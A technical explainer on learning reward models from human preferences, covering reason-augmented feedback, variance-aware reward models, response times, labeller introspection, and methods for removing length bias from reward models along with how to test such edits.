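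*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses this rule to simulate reasons in some of its robot tasks. Its learning method, ReCouPLe, needs no list of features. A neural network turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a list of numbers φ. A language model with fixed weights turns the task description into a list θ and the stated reason into a list ψ, both as long as φ. The reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

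φ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ + remainder.

If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the part of φ along ψ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). The reward splits in the same way. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the reason's part of the reward, and penalises any difference between the two behaviours in the rest of the reward. Another term keeps the reason's part from making up the whole reward.

The main test uses two cubes, one red and one blue, and the robot should handle the larger. In a task called Pick, the larger cube is red in every training comparison, so size and colour are perfectly correlated. The researchers then swap the colours. An ordinary reward model trained on Pick alone ranks 54% of the swapped pairs correctly, while ReCouPLe, trained on Pick and a second task called Place, ranks 82% correctly.

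In the second task, the larger cube is always blue, so colour no longer predicts the right cube across the two tasks. The comparisons therefore identify the weight on size if that weight is the same in both. An ordinary model trained on both tasks still reaches only 60%, perhaps because it can learn to favour red in one and blue in the other. Attaching the reason "the cube is larger" to both tasks discourages this by tying the choices to one shared direction. In Pick alone, the network could represent colour in the direction of the reason and fit equally well, since nothing in the loss links the word "larger" to size. No experiment used reasons on a single task, so the results don't show that a reason can break perfect collinearity by itself.

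The researchers also varied the number of comparisons per task. The table gives accuracy on Pick after the colour swap for models trained on both tasks.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| ReCouPLe | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |

These figures do not clearly show the ceiling that the paper reports for models trained without reasons. On Pick, those models were most accurate with the most data, though on Place their accuracy fell from 82% to 77% between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. The results are stronger evidence that reasons reduce the number of comparisons needed than that models trained without them would never reach the same accuracy.

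Labellers need not give a reason for every choice. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe still scored 78% on Pick. The penalty on the remainder seems essential, because average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73% without it. That penalty amounts to assuming that the stated reason is the only one. A looser version, which lets the remainder differ but favours larger differences in the reason's part, did better in a test where several reasons applied and the background colour was misleading.

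A program generated all the preferences and reasons. In the cube tasks, the stated reason was always the true one, so the results show what truthful reasons could achieve, not how well the method would work with people.

### Judging each answer on its own

Some reward models predict a spread as well as an average, so that they can distinguish an answer everyone finds decent from one that divides people. In a Gaussian reward model, the value of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and

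P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairs therefore cannot fix the level of the rewards or the joint scale of means and spreads. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt could even have its own level and scale. A developer could not then say whether people disagree more about medical answers than about poems.

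Fang and colleagues solve this with two absolute judgements of each answer, which they call anchors. Labellers might say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let the thresholds for these judgements be τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgements that put the answer above each. Writing z for the inverse of Φ applied to each share,

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

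Suppose the developer sets the thresholds at −1 and 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of about 2. If 98% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its spread is only about 1. Direct comparisons between the two would split evenly and would not reveal the difference in spread. A cautious developer could subtract the spread from the mean, which would favour the second answer. When Fang and colleagues used their model to pick the best of several answers, scoring rules that penalised spread gave better results, as judged by a separate reward model.

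Two thresholds let the absolute judgements identify both quantities without any comparisons, whereas a single threshold would give one equation for two unknowns. Comparisons then make the estimates more precise. But this method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good". If the true spread is 1 and people's standards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated spread is 1.41. Comparisons avoid this problem because a person applies the same standard to both answers.

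Absolute judgements can also help to separate features, because they allow comparisons across prompts. Even if the correct answer is always one unit longer than its rival, correct answers to different prompts may differ in length. Their ratings then help to estimate the weight on length, provided that people don't rate answers to some prompts more generously for other reasons.

Fang and colleagues used a stronger reward model or a language model, rather than people, to score each answer, then created anchors by placing thresholds on the scores. They trained models on the MultiPref dataset, in which four people judged each pair. Anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised a Gaussian model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to 80%, but added only half a point on the PPE-P benchmark. Some of the gain may come from the language model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.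 Each anchor also comes from a single score, so it contains little direct information about disagreement between people.

### How strongly labellers prefer an answer

A choice between two answers does not show how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements similar rewards. If a language model has to give up one improvement to get the other, the choices don't reliably show which one to keep.

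Response times may help because people usually decide faster when the difference between two answers is large. Psychologists describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a 2026 paper on adapting to new labellers, uses a version in which the evidence drifts at a rate equal to the difference in reward. With the boundaries used in the paper, this version gives exactly the Bradley–Terry choice rates. The table adds the average decision time as a share of the average for two equally good answers.

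| Difference in reward | Better answer chosen | Relative decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Labellers make nearly the same choices whether the reward difference is 4 or 8, but they decide in half the time when it is 8. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the variance of an estimator that also uses response times grows only linearly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only a new labeller's choices cannot always adapt to that person's reward, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

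These results assume the drift-diffusion model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, assume only that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. Their result applies to the earlier example in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from answer A, 30% lose 3, and A wins 53% of the time despite being worse on average. People with strong feelings should decide quickly, so the choices of B should be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good on average if, at every time t,

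share of B choices made by t ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × share of A choices made by t,

where p is the share of people who choose A. Suppose people make 40% of the B choices but only 20% of the A choices within five seconds. The limit is 1.13 × 20%, or about 23%, so the condition fails and the analyst should not trust the majority. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank answers that nobody compared. When people choose C over A slowly but C over B quickly, A is probably better than B.

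Labelling times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the answers are. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as one labeller's judgements of texts of similar length. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger differences in reward. This requires only that, within each group, labellers choose faster when their preference is stronger. The method also works with other signs of preference strength, such as how far several labellers agree. When each group contains a single comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

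In simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. The results on MultiPref were mixed. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among four labellers | 55.6% |
| Labeller's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |

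Response times did no better than random rankings, perhaps because the recorded time included rating other qualities and writing justifications. The gain from stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement let the model match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it required about 2.8 times as many judgements, because the agreement score used four judgements per pair and ordinary training used one. Four judgements of a pair mostly give a better estimate of its choice rate, so they can't distinguish a weak shared preference from strong opposing ones.

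To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, in more than 25,000 comparisons. The labellers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. The dollar amounts put improvements to different prompts on one scale, if a fix worth $5 really matters five times as much as one worth $1. The labellers had a fixed total budget for all the prompts, but no money changed hands, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. The researchers also divided each labeller's figures by their standard deviation to make different people's answers comparable. This removes differences due to wealth or habit, but also any real difference in how much people care.

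A measure of how strongly a labeller prefers one answer doesn't show which feature caused the preference, however accurate the measure is. In the running example where correctness and length are perfectly collinear, response times and payments would both measure the total lead of 2 more precisely, but they couldn't show how much of it comes from each feature. To find that out, the developer needs to ask labellers for their reasons or show them pairs in which correctness and length vary separately.

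### Whether people know why they chose

Psychologists have long doubted that people know what influences them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position, and many described differences that did not exist.

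Wu ran a similar test with AI answers. Fifty people chose between two answers, then explained their choice on a separate page that showed the chosen answer. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. This is a reason not to collect explanations on a separate page, where labellers can no longer compare the answers. It is weaker evidence about the reasons people give for their real choices, because in the swapped trials the page showed the wrong answer as their choice. Some people who reported no swap also gave explanations that matched their original choice.

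*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers varied the attributes experimentally, so they could estimate the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute, which made accurate reporting easy, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these participants were excluded. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

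The two findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about ordinary reasons for choosing a home or a film, whereas few people would accept position as a reason for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings. Labellers may therefore report accurately how much correctness influenced them, since they would regard it as a good reason, but not how much a confident tone swayed them without their noticing. A developer can check this by giving labellers a small batch of pairs in which the features vary separately, and comparing the weights they report with the weights estimated from their choices. If the weights agree, the developer has more reason to trust the explanations labellers give on other pairs.

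Labellers can also answer extra questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human judgements. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Training labellers to fit the model

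A developer can teach labellers to choose as the model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in a delivery game whose rewards they had explained to the participants. They trained ten people to add up the rewards in each segment of play and choose the higher total, as the standard model assumes. The trained participants' choices matched the model 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for untrained participants. The training also carried over to a different game.

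Training people to follow the regret model, which judges each segment by how far it falls short of the best play, raised agreement from 68.8% to 75.4% but had no effect in the new game. The researchers suspect the calculation tired people out. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the standard model from 55% to 65%, while a question designed for the regret model made almost no difference.

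The two models coincide when a whole answer counts as one step, so these lessons matter more for agents that act over many steps. The idea could also apply to features. For example, a developer could tell labellers to ignore length. If they comply, length stops affecting their choices, but the developer no longer learns whether they valued the extra detail in longer answers.

Training the labellers also can't make up for missing comparisons. In the first game, labellers trained on the standard model followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor play. The researchers had picked the segments at random, and the data had too few pairs in which one segment reached the goal and ended early while the other continued. Without such pairs, a constant added to every step's reward doesn't change the standard model's predictions, so it goes undetected. When the researchers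 added 50 simulated comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often.

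## Editing the reward model without new data, and testing the edit

A developer who cannot collect more comparisons, or more information about them, can still change the reward model. Suppose the correct answer was one unit longer in every training comparison, and the trained model gives correctness and length a weight of 1 each. The developer can discover these weights without new labels by using the model to score short correct answers and long wrong ones. But the developer can't tell from the scores how much weight length should have, so every editing method has to get that from another source.

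### Penalties and projections

The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount k for each unit of length:

edited reward = r(x, y) − k × length.

With k = 1, the weights become 1 for correctness and 0 for length. The edited model ranks answers properly, but a correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 2, because the penalty removes the weight on length without adding it to correctness. Refitting the model with the length weight held at zero would give 2 and 0. Both edits depend on the developer's decision that length deserves no reward. The right k also depends on the weights the model learned. If it had already learned the right weights of 2 and 0, the same penalty would make a correct answer lose to any wrong answer more than two units shorter.

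A projection estimates k instead of guessing it. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the general form. The developer takes a fixed set of test answers, measures a list of features φ for each, and regresses the reward model's scores on them. The coefficients are

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ·r],

where E is the average over the test answers. To remove feature i, the developer subtracts its share of the score:

edited reward = r − gᵢ·φᵢ.

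If the developer repeats the regression on the same test answers after the edit, the coefficient on feature i is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This is because the new coefficients are the old ones minus gᵢ times the coefficients from regressing φᵢ on the whole list, which are 1 for φᵢ itself and 0 for everything else. A check for the targeted bias on these answers therefore always passes, whether or not the edit was a good idea.

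A test that checks whether the edited scores still correlate with length can pass even when the edit has damaged a perfect model. Suppose the reward model has the right weights, 2 for correctness and 0 for length, and the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of the test pairs. A developer who regresses score differences on length differences alone gets a coefficient of 0.8, which is the omitted variable bias calculated earlier. Subtracting it from the length weight leaves weights of 2 and −0.8. The edited scores have no correlation with length in the test pairs, but a correct answer three units longer than a wrong one now scores 0.4 lower.

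Pooling prompts causes a different problem. Suppose two answers to an easy question have lengths 1 and 3 and scores 1 and 3, while two answers to a hard question have lengths 5 and 7 and scores 0 and 2. The longer answer scores 2 points higher on each question, yet the correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, so a pooled projection removes nothing. This happens because each prompt's scores include a constant that comparisons never determine. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and features before the regression avoids the problem.

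Two published methods vary the recipe. Huang and co-authors (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it, assuming that the true reward is independent of length. Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal features. They take long and short answers to the same prompts, find the average difference in features between the two groups, and remove that direction. Their outside information is the choice of texts to contrast and the assumption that nothing worth rewarding lies in the same direction.

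These assumptions can fail because length is sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and co-authors (2025) on two ways of suppressing a length bias. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### Learning features that exclude the bias

A more ambitious approach is to rebuild the features so that the reward model never receives the spurious ones. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and that the text determines their values. The developer also measures a surrogate S for the spurious attribute, such as an answer's length or the presence of a certain phrase. Hidden variables that depend statistically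 on S count as spurious, and the rest count as free of bias.

The theorem assumes that S has a noticeable effect, meaning that if we can't describe a set of hidden-variable values using the bias-free variables alone, the probability of that set must differ between at least two values of S. S needs only two values, such as short and long. Under this assumption, Ng and colleagues prove that if a model reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S, and keeps one block of its own variables independent of S, that block contains exactly the information in the bias-free variables, though perhaps in a different form. If the block contained anything spurious, some range of its values would correspond to a set whose probability changes with S, which would contradict the block's independence from S.

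This theorem does not use labellers' choices. The outside information is the measurement of S and a rule that anything related to S is unwanted. Under this severe rule, if correct answers tend to be longer, correctness counts as spurious because it is not independent of length, and an ideal version of the method would remove it.

In practice, Ng and colleagues apply the rule as a penalty rather than a strict requirement. They train a network to compress each text into a few numbers and reconstruct the text from them, penalizing any dependence of one block of those numbers on S. They then fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to that block. In simulations with known hidden variables, the block and the true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to many correct answers and fewer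 wrong ones in the training data, then varied the correlation between the phrase and correctness in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The theorem does not explain why the method kept information about correctness, because correctness was correlated with the phrase in the training data. Perhaps the penalty was too weak to remove all of that information.

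The paper's second theorem replaces the measured surrogate with several labellers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If tastes vary enough, the variables that all the labellers use are identified. For example, if one labeller responds to correctness and length and another to correctness and politeness, correctness is the shared variable. The shared variables are the causal ones only if every labeller responds to all the causal features and no spurious feature influences every labeller. The outside information is therefore a record of who judged what, plus the assumption that no bias is shared by all the labellers. If a confident tone impressed every labeller, it would count as causal. The theorem also applies to numerical rewards, not choices between pairs, and the experiments test only the version with a surrogate.

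Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use neither a surrogate nor separate labellers. Their model splits a language model's numerical summary of the prompt and answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with three other terms:

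- a penalty on the amount of information in each part, which keeps the causal part compact
- a reconstruction term, which requires the two parts together to reproduce the original summary
- an adversary, which learns to predict choices from the non-causal part while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

None of these terms specifies which features are spurious. If length predicts choices, the Bradley–Terry loss tends to keep it in the causal part, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. If length and correctness are perfectly collinear, nothing in the objective favours storing correctness over length. The only outside information is a preference for compact representations and whatever the base model learned in pretraining. The paper supports the split mainly with experiments, not an identifiability theorem.

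In experiments, language models trained with this reward model through reinforcement learning on mathematics answered 89.6% of questions correctly on benchmarks outside the training data, compared with 83.1% for a standard reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative. In a sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues opened 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones with "Sure, here is the response:", then added the phrase to a random 30% of the test answers. On familiar kinds of prompt, the standard model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on clean data, and theirs was 1.7 points less accurate.

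That robustness can't have come from the comparisons. If the phrase was added independently to each answer, then whenever only one answer in a training pair had it, that answer was chosen 16 times out of 17. The best predictor of the training choices would therefore reward the phrase heavily, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. Something in the design must have prevented the model from doing so, and it might not do the same for another feature.

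### Why removing one bias can lead to another

A language model trained on an edited reward still moves towards high-scoring answers, but may do so in a different way. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after cases where removing one bias shifts optimization pressure onto another spurious feature without improving true quality.

The effect is easiest to calculate for reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

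starting probability × exp(reward / β).

When the features of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve and the reward is linear, this shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Suppose the features are length, confidence of tone and correctness, each with variance 1. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, but only correctness has true value. Removing length from the reward then lowers average length by 1/β. It also shifts every other feature's average by −1/β times that feature's correlation with length.

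The table shows the consequences for four starting models, with β = 1 and no correlation between confidence and correctness.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
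| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the middle rows, longer answers are less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats. Rewarding length therefore lowered confidence, and confidence rises when the edit removes that reward. In the last row, longer answers tend to be correct, so removing the reward for length also reduces correctness somewhat.

Suppose the developer tests the edited reward model on a fixed collection of answers in which the three features are uncorrelated. The four cases differ only in the starting language model, so the test answers, the reward model, the edit and the true reward are the same in each. Any score calculated from them, including ranking accuracy, win rate and correlation with length, is therefore the same in each case, even if the developer knows the true value of every test answer. This is the idea behind the paper's proof that no score on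 a fixed test distribution can separate success, substitution and overcorrection.

The paper's construction gives length a correlation of +0.5 with the second spurious feature in the middle cases, so that feature also falls when the developer removes length. The paper counts a shift in either direction as redirection. This definition seems too broad, since a fall in unwarranted confidence would be welcome, but the proof still holds if the sign of the correlation is reversed, as in the table.

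Fixed tests can still be informative, although the theorem shows that they can't settle the matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and co-authors (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a language model against each. Higher accuracy on RewardBench tended to go with better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the language model's best-scoring answer was selected and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, the developer can weight each one by exp(reward / β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

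A matching theorem shows that it is sufficient to compare two language models, one optimised against the original reward and one against the edited reward. The changes in true reward and in each listed spurious feature between the two models determine the outcome. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions and can be read from the last three columns of the table. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

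### What happened when researchers penalised length

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against a widely used 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer, and ran each version with four random seeds. They then tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, for which they also asked the models for the probability that each answer was right. Brackets show 95% intervals.

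| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But at the highest setting, the model gave more wrong answers and stated higher confidence in them, and its stated confidence became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy close to their original values, so the penalty caused these problems. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

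The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, which is plausible because reward models tend to favour confident wording and a length penalty discourages caveats. However, they did not directly test whether the model had started relying more on confidence to raise its reward. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the widening gap came from lost accuracy, which overcorrection could also cause. The experiment used one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts, with a fixed penalty instead of an estimated projection.

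### Retests and a survey of published methods

The researchers also retested the methods of Huang and co-authors and of Fein and colleagues on five reward models. For each prompt, a reward model scored 64 answers from a small language model and selected the highest-scoring one. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all AlpacaEval answers, Huang and co-authors' calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model selects among answers to the same prompt, and the correlations within each prompt looked different. The table averages results over the five reward models.

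| | No edit | Calibration | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of length correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of length correlation within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On average, calibration slightly increased the dependence on length within a prompt, and three of the reward models switched from preferring longer AlpacaEval answers to preferring shorter ones. An automatic judge that adjusts for length compared the AlpacaEval answers selected with and without calibration. Calibration made the selected answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two, though no win rate was more than 2 points from 50%. The largest loss was in mathematics, where one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

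Removing a direction did better. It reduced the AlpacaEval correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four of them, but the fifth model's selected answers won only 46.2% of their comparisons. The method may have done better partly because Fein and colleagues find their direction by contrasting answers to the same prompt. The comparison is not entirely neutral, since Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. It also used the calibration at its default strength, although Huang and co-authors had found that a stronger setting worked better on RewardBench. In their own tests, the calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models.

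*Reward Bias Substitution* then surveys 30 published works on reducing reward model biases. In five of them, counting the two retests, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these is a length penalty for DPO by Park and co-authors (2024). In one configuration, a judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries about 56% of the time without the penalty and 45% with it. Another twelve works reported better results after optimisation but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. They include Crome, the method based on edited answers, whose authors checked length and refusals. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the edit's effect on true quality after optimisation.

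None of the 30 therefore supplied the evidence that the second theorem requires, and none measured confidence in the optimised model's answers. This standard is demanding, and a method that misses it hasn't necessarily failed. Many of the twelve probably improved their systems, but their evidence can't rule out a loss on some kind of task or feature that they left out.

### Checking an edit

A developer who has diagnosed a bias and edited the reward model can use these results to test the edit. Before testing, the developer should list the features that the edit might disturb, such as confidence, agreement with the user, formatting and refusals. The list should begin with features that correlate with the target in the starting model's answers.

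The developer then optimises the same starting model twice, once against the original reward and once against the edited one. Picking the best of many answers takes little compute and is a reasonable first attempt, but a short run of reinforcement learning is closer to real use. The two rewards should have a similar spread of scores. A smaller spread acts like a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the developer could otherwise mistake weaker training for a successful correction, and ranking accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

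Next, the developer compares the two models' answers on the average of every listed feature and on true quality. Measuring quality requires more than one test, as the contrast between MMLU and TriviaQA shows, and several training runs. In the length experiment, 1,000 TriviaQA questions would give a standard error of about 1.6 points for a single model, yet the 95% interval at the highest penalty spans 23 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between the four runs, so adding questions would barely narrow the interval.

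If quality has fallen, the developer can try removing only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the feature's estimated contribution. If one of these partial edits beats the original reward, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the feature probably either carried real information about quality or was correlated with it in the starting model's answers, and the developer should try another remedy.

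Finally, the developer repeats the whole comparison from a second starting model, preferably from a different family. An edit can succeed with one model and fail with the other, because longer answers may tend to be more correct in one and more padded in the other. The paper also recommends estimating the projection on two sets of test answers, for instance one judged by people and one judged by an AI system, since they may lead to different edits.

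If an edit passes, it has worked for the listed features, the starting models tried and the amount of optimisation applied. An unmeasured feature may still have shifted, and harder optimisation may expose the shift. Comparing averages can also miss a change that raises confidence on some prompts and lowers it on others. Passing also doesn't show that the edited reward is the true one, since many rewards could produce similar behaviour in these tests.

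True quality has to be measured with reference answers, software that checks results, experts or new human judgements. The reward model under test can't be used, and neither can an AI judge that shares its biases, because both would favour the errors that the developer is looking for. Editing can therefore spare the developer from relabelling the training data, but not from gathering outside evidence. For open-ended answers, the developer usually has to ask people to compare the two models' outputs. With 1,000 such comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. But if those people also favour length or a confident tone, the developer needs some other way to check the answers.
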